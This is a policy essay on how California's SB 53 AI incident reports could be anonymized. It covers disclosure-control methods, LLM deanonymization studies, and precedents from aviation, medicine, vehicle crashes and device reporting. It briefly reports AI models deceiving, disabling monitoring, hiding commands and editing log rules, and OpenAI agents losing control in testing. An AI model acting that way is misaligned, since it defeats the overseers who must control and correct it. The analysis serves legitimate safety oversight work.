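In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous biological and cyber requests. In May, the forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives the number of exchanges or an example of a weakness that a member fixed as a result.

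The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists reports on subjects such as safety testing and security for AI agents, but no report on pooled incidents. In November the forum released a system that rates cyber jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easily people can discover and use them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to the established method for scoring software vulnerabilities.

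Security experts from member companies worked on the rating system, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* does not attribute it to information shared under the agreement or give the number of jailbreaks in each tier. The forum could publish those numbers without describing any of the techniques. By late 2026, it had published guidance and progress updates, but no anonymized incident accounts or statistics from the agreement.

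The forum thinks voluntary sharing is generally better than mandatory reporting for near misses and less serious incidents. Like Bommasani and colleagues, it worries that broad reporting rules could make important cases harder to spot, and it adds that they could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. These concerns are reasonable, but the forum's members would also have to do the extra reporting, and legislators can't learn from a private channel whether near misses are becoming more common. GovAI's proposal to require near-miss reports would give the government that information, and developers could still exchange the technical details privately.

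In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's director told a House subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and on when the government might disclose information they provide voluntarily. Aviation's experience suggests that clear rules on disclosure matter. Airlines agreed to share data under written limits on its use, and they continued to participate as the system grew.

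The forum also plans to bring in frontier developers that are not members. Separately, three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a safety standards body by early 2027 that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A body that set standards and inspected companies would resemble INPO more than the forum's present agreement does.

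### What can work with only a few companies

Some of these methods would be hard to copy in an industry with about a dozen frontier developers:

| Feature | Does it need many companies? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous totals | Usually | A total from one or two companies may reveal whose incidents it covers |
| Industry benchmarks | Yes | With two members, each can work out the other's figure from the average |
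| Trends by cause | Not necessarily | They need enough incidents over time, which could come from a few companies |
| A trusted intermediary | No | Even two competitors may prefer to send their reports to a neutral body |
| Legal limits on use | No | They protect one company's report as easily as a thousand |
| Common definitions | No | They make even two reports easier to compare |
| Named sharing among members | No | Members already know who supplied the information |

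When a benchmark averages only two developers, each can calculate the other's figure. If the average is four incidents and one developer had two, the other must have had six. ASIAS avoids this by combining data from many airlines, although a benchmark for an unusual aircraft that only two airlines fly would have the same weakness.

California could start with the features that work at any size. Cal OES could use common definitions, limit how other agencies use the reports, and have a neutral body analyse technical details that its own staff don't understand. These steps would make the reports more useful, but a well-informed reader could still identify the companies.

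Pooling may be more valuable when incidents are rare. *Safety Data Sharing*, a guide from the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), says that pooling particularly helps operators that generate too little data to understand their own risks. A frontier developer may have plenty of data about its models but only one serious deception incident in several years. It could learn more from three detailed accounts of other companies' incidents than from a precise industry average.

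## Whether a company can still be identified when few companies report

Statistical agencies often have to publish figures about industries with only a few companies. They use methods called disclosure control to stop readers from working out which company is behind a figure. To see how these methods would apply to California's report, suppose that four developers had these incidents in 2026:

| Developer | Incidents | What happened |
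|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Deception, twice in internal use and once in a customer's use |
| B | 1 | Deception in internal use |
| C | 1 | Loss of control in a customer's use, which injured one person |
| D | 0 | Nothing reportable |

B has announced its incident and said that it had no others. D has not yet released a model to customers.

### What readers can learn from a total of five

Suppose Cal OES publishes only the total, which is five. A subtracts its own three incidents and learns that its rivals had two. B has announced one of those, so the other belongs to C or D. Any developer can subtract its own count x from the total T to get its rivals' combined count, T − x. An outside reader can subtract only the incident that B announced, which leaves four among A, C and D.

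Legislators would want more than a total, but each added column gives readers more to work with:

| Cal OES publishes | What A can work out | What an outside reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| The total: 5 | C or D had one incident | A, C and D had four incidents between them |
| The type: 4 deception, 1 loss of control | C or D lost control of a model, and somebody was hurt or killed | A, C and D had three deception incidents and one loss of control |
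| Internal use as well: 3 deception incidents in internal use; 1 deception and 1 loss of control outside it | C lost control of a model, because D has no customers | The two incidents outside internal use belong to A or C |

A learns about the injury from the category alone, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

*Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British official statisticians, distinguishes identity disclosure, in which a reader works out who is in the data, from attribute disclosure, in which a reader learns something new about them. Company A has both identified company C and learned something new about it. Readers can also learn something about a whole group without identifying which member each report came from. If Cal OES reported that every developer had had a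 deception incident, readers would know that each company had had one without matching incidents to companies.

Most surveys cover only a sample, so a reader can't be sure that a particular person or company is in the data. Developers don't have this protection, because SB 53 requires all of them to report. A zero in California's report is also more informative than a zero in a survey for the same reason. If the report shows no stolen model weights, readers know that no developer reported a theft that met the legal definition.

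A real report might cover a dozen developers, which would make A's subtraction less revealing. But most developers would probably have no incidents in a typical year, and readers could use the news to rule some out.

### How agencies decide which figures are unsafe

The simplest test is a minimum count, under which an agency publishes a figure only if at least m companies contributed to it. The Government Analysis Function says that in British business surveys, statisticians may not publish the exact number of contributors if there are fewer than five, and that they need a business's written consent to publish a table that would disclose information about it. Four developers can never meet a minimum of five. They might meet the minimum of four that applies to American telecommunications outages, but only if D, which reported nothing, counts as a contributor. Cal OES could similarly ask companies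 for consent, and B might well agree because it has already announced its incident.

If Cal OES published a list of incidents instead of a table, it could apply k-anonymity, which requires every incident to match at least k − 1 others on all the details that a reader could look up elsewhere. If the list gave each incident's type and whether it involved internal use, the three incidents of deception in internal use would match, but the other two would each be unique, so k would be 1. Without those two columns, k would be 5, but readers would learn only the total.

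Even a group of three matching incidents might not hide a company's identity, because all three could come from the same company. Here, two of the incidents are A's, and B has already announced the third as its own. Cal OES would therefore need to count the companies in each group as well as the incidents.

Agencies use other rules for amounts of money. Suppose A's incidents caused $40 million in damage, B's $2 million and C's $1 million, and Cal OES wants to publish the total of $43 million. Under a dominance rule, a total is unsafe to publish if the n largest contributors account for more than a set percentage of it. With n = 1 and a limit of 75%, this total is unsafe because A accounts for 93%.

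The p-percent rule tests whether one company could estimate another's figure too closely. B can subtract its own $2 million from the total and estimate A's damage at $41 million, which is only 2.5% too high. If X is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the total is unsafe when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

With p = 10, the left side is $1 million and the right side is $4 million, so Cal OES should not publish the total. Under the same rule, it could publish the number of incidents, because the left side would be 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 and the right side only 0.3. But B could still work out that A had at most four incidents, when it had three. The rule therefore works better for amounts of money than for very small counts.

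### Blanking out and merging figures

Suppose that Cal OES wants to publish this table but has decided to blank out any entry of 1 or 2:

| | Internal use | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Blanking out only the two 1s in the middle column lets readers recover both from the row totals. For example, there were four deception incidents and three were in internal use, so the missing entry is 1. To prevent this, agencies also remove some entries that would be safe to publish on their own. *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary from the Dutch statistics office CBS, calls this complementary suppression. Agencies try to leave enough doubt about the risky entries while removing as little as possible.

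Removing all four inner entries would still not be enough. If y is the number of deception incidents in internal use, the totals fix the other three entries at 4 − y, 3 − y and y − 2. None of these can be negative, so y must be 2 or 3. A knows about its own two incidents and B's one, so it can conclude that y is 3 and fill in the whole table.

Two of the totals, the 1 and the 2, are also below the minimum. If Cal OES blanks them out, it must also remove the 4 and the 3, leaving only the 5. Otherwise, readers could subtract the 4 and the 3 from 5 to recover the missing totals.

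Using coarser categories loses less information. Cal OES could combine three years of incidents, though legislators would wait longer for a breakdown. It could also round the total to the nearest five. A published figure of 5 would mean anything from 3 to 7, so A would learn only that its rivals had between zero and four incidents. B's announcement would rule out zero. Legislators could still tell five incidents from fifty, which is probably the difference that matters most to them.

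### Comparing one report with another

Two tables that are each safe to publish can reveal confidential information when combined. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of one table covering people aged 15 to 19 and another covering those aged 15 to 18. Anyone can subtract the second from the first to get figures for 19-year-olds. Legislators might ask California for a separate total for large frontier developers, because only they face penalties for failing to report. If C were the only smaller developer, subtracting the large developers' four incidents from the overall total of five would reveal that C had one.

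Successive annual reports create the same problem. Suppose the January 2028 report revises the total for 2026 from five to six, and the extra incident is a deception in internal use. Readers can tell that one incident was reported late or took a long time to review. If D was the only developer in the news during 2027 over something that happened in December 2026, they will probably connect the extra incident to D.

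An amended report can be just as revealing. If the total stays at five but deception incidents fall from four to three and losses of control rise from one to two, a developer has probably reclassified an incident after learning that somebody was hurt. A journalist could then look for a company that had recently announced a new investigation.

Cal OES can avoid this by leaving old figures unchanged and adding late incidents to the next report, as SB 53 provides. Sorting incidents by the year they happened would make it easier for legislators to compare years, but with so few incidents, the late ones would stand out, which could make the companies that reported them easier to identify.

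### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from a publication about one person, company or event. An agency usually meets it by adding a random number, or noise, to each figure. Take two sets of reports that are identical except that one of them lacks a single protected item, such as one incident. For every possible publication, the method must satisfy:

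Probability with the item ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The same limit must hold the other way round. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. With ε = 1, no published figure can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the incident as without it. The limit still holds if a reader knows about every other incident, which restricts what A can learn by subtraction.

A common choice is Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero but occasionally large. Its scale is s/ε, where s is the most that one protected item could change the total. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−tε/s), so 95% of the time the noise changes the total by less than about 3s/ε.

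| What Cal OES protects | s | ε | 95% error | Likely range for a true total of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 1 | ±3 | 2 to 8 |
| One company's whole record, up to four incidents | 4 | 1 | ±12 | −7 to 17 |
| The same record, with weaker protection | 4 | 4 | ±3 | 2 to 8 |

Protecting one incident limits how confident readers can be about whether it happened. When ε = 1, the published total can raise a reader's estimate of that chance from 50% to 73% at most. The protection is weaker for all three of A's incidents taken together. A reader who knew the other companies' figures, and thought A equally likely to have had none or three, could become up to 95% sure which was true.

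Protecting the company requires enough noise to hide all the incidents it might have had. With ε = 1, the error is then ±12, more than twice a total of five. Cal OES could cut the error back to ±3 by raising ε to 4, but a figure could then be up to 55 times as likely with A's record as without it. Each new report also weakens the protection, so five annual reports with ε = 1 add up to ε = 5 for a company that appears in all of them.

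The US Census Bureau has adopted differential privacy for large-scale use, according to Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary of federal guidance on the method. An error of 12 hardly matters in a count of a million people. California legislators would probably be better off with the exact total, even though company A could subtract its own incidents from it.

### What readers already know

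All these methods depend on guessing what readers know from other sources. SB 53 requires a developer releasing a frontier model to publish its release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. If a de-identified account mentioned a video model that had been on sale for two weeks, a reader could probably use these documents to identify the company.

California law also requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. Suppose Larkspur rewrote its framework in April to block its models' access to logging rules. A reader who later saw an anonymized account of a model changing a logging rule would readily suspect Larkspur.

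The wording of an account can also identify a company. Larkspur's staff may have their own name for the monitoring tool, or describe failures the way the company's blog does. Cal OES should rewrite each company's short statement in standard terms and not quote from it.

### How well language models can identify companies

Language models can now do much of the work of comparing an anonymous account with everything that a dozen companies have published, which until recently might have taken a reader hours. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) ran a test much like the case of the four developers. They removed names, dates and share-price movements from 400 sets of news about large American companies, then asked models to pick the right company out of four.

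The four candidates were in the same industry and were similar in size and amount of news. A guess based only on the amount of news would have been right 28% of the time. The commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, but one open model was right only 32% of the time. The models were released after the news was published, so they may have memorized some of it in training.

Famous companies are especially easy to recognize. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify companies from transcripts of their calls with investors after names, numbers, places and dates were masked. Without a list of candidates, the model identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, in 66% of calls by large companies in general, and in 31% of calls by small ones. Frontier developers are probably more like Apple than like a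 typical small company because they get so much press coverage.

The original calls may have been in GPT-4o's training data, whereas nobody will have seen a confidential incident report. The model also had a lot of text to draw on. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it single masked headlines about the largest companies, it named the right company only 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. With headlines from after its training period, it did no better than chance. A one-sentence account in California's report should therefore be much safer than a full page, unless the incident has already been in the news.

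Figures published without any narrative can be even safer. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reports that when stock names and dates were hidden in market data, ten attackers recovered both in at most 1.5% of cases. But there are thousands of stocks, while a table of incidents at four developers leaves only four possible companies for each incident, even if the table contains little text.

Models that can search the web are a greater threat to the anonymity of written accounts. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people and asked models to identify the people. The best five of 15 set-ups identified 47% to 48% of them. Three open models identified 15% to 28% even without searching. The people had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, so they were probably easier to find than most.

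Wen and Li also tested ways of protecting the interviews, using 143 that at least one model had already solved:

| Protection | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original editing | 75% |
| Software masks names and similar details | 62% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 46% |
| A trained model removes the most revealing passages | 35% |
| False details replace true ones | 34% |

After the software masked names, at least one model could still identify 85% of the people from ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time. Adding false details protected identities best on average, but it sometimes failed because some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. A state agency also can't put invented facts in an official report.

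Removing revealing passages therefore looks like the best option for Cal OES, but it makes accounts less useful. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to predict credit-rating downgrades from transcripts of calls with investors. Its predictions were clearly worse when it used anonymized transcripts. Numbers and the names of companies and people were the most important details to keep. For example, laying off 10,000 workers may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company.

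The same could happen with an incident. A model that hid its commands for nine days after a careful company had tested it for months is more worrying than one that hid them for nine minutes in an early trial. If Cal OES removes the duration and the testing history, readers can't tell the two incidents apart.

Before publishing an account, Cal OES staff could give it to several models with web search and ask them to name the company. If the models repeatedly name the right one, an editor could remove one detail at a time until they no longer do. Staff would need to use models running on the state's own computers and avoid searching for sensitive details, because an outside company could otherwise see the draft. Even if the models fail, the company could still be identifiable, since rivals know things that are not online and next year's models will be better.

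### Employees who report to the Attorney General

Employee disclosures put the employee most at risk, and the most dangerous reader is likely to be a manager at the same company. The Attorney General's report covers only safety staff. Suppose A has six such employees and only two of them knew about an incident. If the report mentions a disclosure about that incident, A's managers can narrow the source to those two.

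A company may recognize a report about itself from very little information. If the report states that one employee accused a company of hiding a deception incident, the public will not know which company it was, but a company that has hidden one will know at once that the accusation could be about itself. More accurate disclosures are easier for the guilty company to recognize.

Managers may also have seen an earlier version of an employee's report. Large developers must let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share the concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the employee has accused. An employee who gets no satisfactory answer may then take the same concern to the Attorney General. If the public report repeats details or phrasing from the internal complaint, an officer could match the two and work out roughly when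 the employee first raised the concern.

Language models make it easier to identify a person from text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized what each user had written, removed direct identifiers and asked an AI agent to find the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

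People who link to their real profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. But Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists about how they used AI, and judged that it had correctly identified nine of the scientists. AI safety staff also often publish papers and discuss their work online. An employer could compare a quotation in the Attorney General's report with the writing of six employees, which is far easier than searching the whole internet.

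The Attorney General should therefore publish less about each disclosure than Cal OES publishes about each incident, and should remove quotations, job titles, model names and exact dates. Adding random noise to the counts would not help much, because the noise needed to hide a single employee's disclosure at ε = 1 gives an error of ±3, and there may be only two or three disclosures in a year. The office would do better to show employees what it plans to publish and ask for their consent, as British statisticians do with businesses.

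SB 53 also gives employees some protection if a company identifies them. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This is strong legal protection, but an employee may still lose a job and spend years in court.

### Whether some re-identification is acceptable

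It may not matter much if readers can sometimes identify a company. The exclusions in SB 53 protect secrets and security, not reputation. The California Legislature protected employees' confidentiality in the Attorney General's report but did not do the same for companies in Cal OES's report. On this view, if a reader works out that a company had an incident, the company may be embarrassed but has lost nothing the exclusions were meant to protect.

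This argument is fairly strong for totals. A learns that C had an incident and that somebody was hurt, but not how C's systems work. The alternative may be to publish almost nothing, which would defeat the purpose of the report.

However, the act requires "anonymized" information, and legislators probably expected that to hide the developer's identity. Cal OES can't reasonably ignore this requirement just because the exclusions don't mention reputation. It could take reasonable steps to hide each company's identity without promising that nobody will ever guess it.

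The argument is weaker for detailed accounts, because a harmless detail can become dangerous once readers know which company it describes. Attackers gain little from knowing that some developer's model could edit its own log rules. If they can tell that the developer is Larkspur, and Larkspur has not fixed the weakness, they know where to attack. When Cal OES decides whether publishing an account would compromise cybersecurity, it should assume that readers will identify the company. If publication would compromise cybersecurity, the office can delay it until the company has fixed the weakness.

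Companies may also become less candid. The Government Analysis Function warns that businesses may supply poor-quality information if they don't trust statisticians to protect it, even when the law requires them to respond. A developer reporting under SB 53 could make its short statement so vague that Cal OES would have little to publish.

Readers will also misidentify companies. In Wen and Li's experiment, when a model had found the right name in its search results but did not choose it, it named the wrong person in 82% of cases. A journalist could similarly blame D for C's loss of control. D would probably deny it, and readers would then suspect C.

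## What is gained and lost when companies are not named

Readers of California's first incident report will not learn which AI models pose a threat, as CalMatters pointed out. Defenders of anonymity expect companies to report more, and more frankly, if the reports can't embarrass them, while critics expect companies to take more care if everyone can see which of them failed. Authorities in aviation, medicine and road safety have tried both approaches.

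### Denmark's 2001 reporting law

Danish pilots used to file incident reports with no protection against prosecution or press requests. In 1997 the country's aviation authority had to reveal the contents of some reports under the freedom of information law. Aircraft operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

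Air traffic controllers were also keeping quiet about their mistakes. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained why on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee took up the matter. Parliament changed the law unanimously the next year. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) gives its main terms:

- Pilots, controllers, aircraft mechanics and airports must report incidents, and anyone who fails to do so can be fined.
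- People who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline over the incident. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- The reports are exempt from the freedom of information law, and anyone who breaks their confidentiality commits an offence.

The law came into force in August 2001. The figures for controllers come from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic service, via GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group. The figure for pilots comes from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

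| Type of report | Year before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from controllers | 15 | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation, in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow | 15 | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Pilots' reports about flight operations | Not given | More than 75% higher over two years |

The rise from 15 to 980 greatly exaggerates the effect of legal protection, because the new rules also covered matters such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. Judging by the two figures of 15, controllers had previously reported little except losses of separation. Reports of those roughly tripled, which is a fairer comparison.

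Even that increase had several possible causes. Reporting became compulsory at the same time as reporters gained immunity. Naviair also set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report by computer, briefed them on the law, and began telling them what it had done about their reports. Nobody can separate the effect of immunity from those of the other changes.

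The fall in reports after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because Christensen mentions no other change in the rules at the time. But he gives no counts, and two years of data can't rule out an unrelated decline. Similar evidence about punishment comes from the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged three controllers after an airliner had to abandon its take-off in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' reports still fell by 50%, according to the journalist Moxon.

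The Danish authority published useful information without identifying individuals. Its annual anonymized report contained mainly statistics until 2003 and later added analysis and the authority's response. In autumn 2002 the authority ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it shouldn't. Analysts had traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. The initial rise may simply be because the campaign made pilots more likely to report.

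### Legal protection in medicine

The medical evidence is weaker because most of it comes from staff surveys. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 59% of 211 respondents said they worried about legal action if they reported an error, and 49% worried about discipline. About 28% feared that someone would track them down even if they left out their details.

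Some surveys also compare these fears with how often people report. *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals* covered 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital. Staff who feared a legal penalty had about a third the odds of reporting that other staff had. The odds were similarly low for staff who said they got no feedback on their reports, and 3.6 times as high for staff with training as for staff without it. Fear of punishment may therefore be only one of several obstacles, and perhaps not the largest.

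A survey taken at one time can't show whether fear keeps nurses from reporting. Nurses who never report may instead fear the system because they know little about it. *Incident Reporting Behaviours and Associated Factors among Nurses*, a study of another Ethiopian hospital, also found a link between reporting and fear of legal penalties but notes that its design cannot establish cause and effect.

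*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* compared reporting rates across English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Trusts whose staff said reports were kept confidential had slightly higher rates. The correlation was 0.17, so differences in confidentiality could account for only about 3% of the variation in reporting. Encouragement to report had a somewhat stronger correlation, at 0.26.

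A better test would change legal protection at some hospitals but not others. In a 2012 Cochrane review, *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*, Parmelli and colleagues looked for controlled studies of any method of increasing reporting. They found only four that met their standards and could not draw firm conclusions. It is reasonable to think legal protection helps, but the medical research does not show by how much.

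### Do these findings apply to AI companies?

The Danish law has more in common with SB 53 than a voluntary system like ASRS does. Both laws make reporting compulsory, penalize failure to report, and exempt the reports from public records requests. But the Danish law gives immunity to controllers who report a mistake on time, and SB 53 offers no such protection to AI companies that report an incident on time. If immunity produced most of Denmark's increase, confidentiality alone is unlikely to have the same effect in California.

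A company also has different reasons to stay silent than a controller does. It fears lawsuits and lost business rather than the loss of a licence or a career. In *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, health officials described similar fears among hospitals. Some hospitals recorded incidents internally but did not pass them on because they doubted the national system was confidential. One official wanted a law to guarantee that reporting was safe for the hospital itself. These are a few officials' opinions, but they suggest that organizations worry about exposure too.

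On the other hand, a company may find it harder than a pilot to hide an incident. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake, while dozens of engineers may know that a model disabled its monitoring, and SB 53 protects some of them if they tell the Attorney General. A large penalty should therefore persuade most companies to report clear cases. It will have less effect on doubtful cases, and it can't force a company to write a helpful account. If SB 53's confidentiality has any effect, it will probably change the quality of reports more than their number.

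Protecting individuals has improved their reports, according to the people who read them. ASRS officials said in *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) that American air traffic controllers' reports had become more candid and detailed after the controllers got their own voluntary reporting programme. There is no comparable evidence for reports that companies must file.

### Crash reports that name the company

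The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes and publishes the reports with the companies' names. The requirement, introduced in 2021 by Standing General Order 2021-01, covers self-driving vehicles and cars with driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control speed while a human supervises.

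Under the version that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Crashes of vehicles with driver assistance count only if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies report less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles once a month if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

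NHTSA publishes a table with a row for each report, including the company, vehicle model, date, city, injuries and road conditions. Companies can claim that three items are confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. These are some of the most useful for understanding why a crash happened. In 2025 Tesla withheld the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while Waymo, its main competitor, published its own. Readers knew whose car had crashed but often not how, whereas ASRS reports describe how an incident happened without naming the company.

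Outsiders have still learned a great deal from the data. In a 2023 analysis, *The Washington Post* counted 736 American crashes since 2019 that involved Autopilot, 17 of them fatal. When NHTSA first released figures a year earlier, only three deaths had been linked to the system. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) combined the federal reports with Californian records and found that self-driving vehicles did better than human drivers in most of the situations compared, but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. The *Post* needed the company's name, but the 2024 study could have done most of its analysis without company names, as long as each report described the conditions of the crash.

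The names also tempt readers to make unfair comparisons. In June 2022 NHTSA published the first ten months of data on driver assistance, with 273 crashes for Tesla and 90 for Honda. The Associated Press gave rough figures for the number of cars on the road with each company's system:

| | Tesla | Honda |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 273 | 90 |
| Cars with the system | About 830,000 | About 6 million |
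| Cars for each reported crash | About 3,000 | About 67,000 |

Tesla reported more than 20 times as many crashes per car as Honda, but Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, while Honda relied on customers' reports and could have missed many crashes. Crashes per car is also a poor measure because it doesn't account for how many miles people drove with the system on. NHTSA warned readers about both problems. It added that several companies may report the same crash, so there can be more reports than crashes.

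Tesla has complained about this too. In December 2024 Reuters reported that the company thought the rule was unfair because its better data made it appear responsible for too large a share of crashes. The complaint is reasonable and would apply to AI developers as well, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more deception than one that barely looks. The study of English hospitals gives another reason for caution, because it found no significant link between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate.

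Companies can file false reports even when they are named and face penalties. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Confidentiality might have made Cruise more candid, but NHTSA would still have needed other evidence, such as the vehicle's video, to check its report.

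### Millions of device reports outside the public database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a public database of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, called MAUDE. Researchers, journalists and doctors use it to look for dangerous products. From the late 1990s, however, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of filing a report for each event. The summaries went into an internal database. Manufacturers still had to report deaths individually.

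The FDA's reason was sensible, since thousands of nearly identical reports take a long time to process and may add little to what the agency already knows. But besides simplifying the paperwork, the FDA took the events out of public view, and many people who relied on MAUDE did not know that anything was missing.

One of them was a surgeon, Douglas Kwazneski, who searched MAUDE after a surgical stapler jammed during an operation and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News told his story in March 2019 in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores of Medical Devices*, and reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. The public MAUDE database showed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions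 in 2016, while the internal database held nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions.

The day after the story came out, the FDA warned doctors about staplers and said it had received more than 41,000 reports about them since 2011, including 366 deaths. It ended the programme and in June 2019 released about 5.7 million reports covering two decades. In 2021 it put surgical staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class, so manufacturers now need FDA review before selling new ones. The agency still accepts summaries of some malfunctions under a newer programme, but it publishes them in MAUDE.

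The FDA had the reports, the manufacturers' names and the power to act all along. It may have been working on staplers before Jewett's story, and a regulator can act on confidential reports without telling anyone. But surgeons choosing a stapler did not have this information, and outsiders could not ask why the FDA had taken so little public action. California's annual report should at least avoid the worst of this secrecy by giving a total. A yearly figure of 10,000 stapler malfunctions would have alerted surgeons even without the manufacturers' names, though they would not have known which staplers to avoid.

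### Does naming change what companies do?

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) provides some of the best evidence on the effects of naming companies. In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, began to issue press releases naming employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Employers just above the cut-off had probably behaved much like those just below it, but normally only those above it got a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened in the areas around the two groups of employers.

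After OSHA named a workplace in a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Most of the benefit came from employers that feared being named next. Employers might have learned from an anonymous press release which violations OSHA was looking for, but not what it was like to be named.

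The result applies only partly to incident reports. OSHA's inspectors found the violations, so an employer that wanted to avoid bad publicity could only improve safety or hope that no inspector came. An AI developer that reports its own incidents can also look less hard for them or describe them more vaguely. Naming companies should therefore work better for the results of independent audits, which Illinois will require, than for incidents that companies report themselves.

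*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) directly compared public and private reporting in Wisconsin. A public report named 24 hospitals, while other hospitals received either a private report on their own performance or no report. The publicly named hospitals made more effort to improve, especially where they had scored badly. They were not chosen at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Still, the study suggests that telling a company privately how it performs is not a complete substitute for telling the public.

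### What happened after OpenAI was named

The public knew within days that OpenAI's models were behind the July attack on Hugging Face. On 4 August MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had directed the company to keep all its records of the incident. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

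Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's demands include court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the court orders could matter more. No court has ruled on the allegations.

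During the investigation, OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reports. Most of them might never appear in California's annual report, because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly.

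Suppose instead that the attack had qualified as a critical safety incident, neither company had announced it, and the public had learned only of an anonymous total in January 2027.

| What happened in 2026 | Could the anonymous total have prompted it? |
|---|---|
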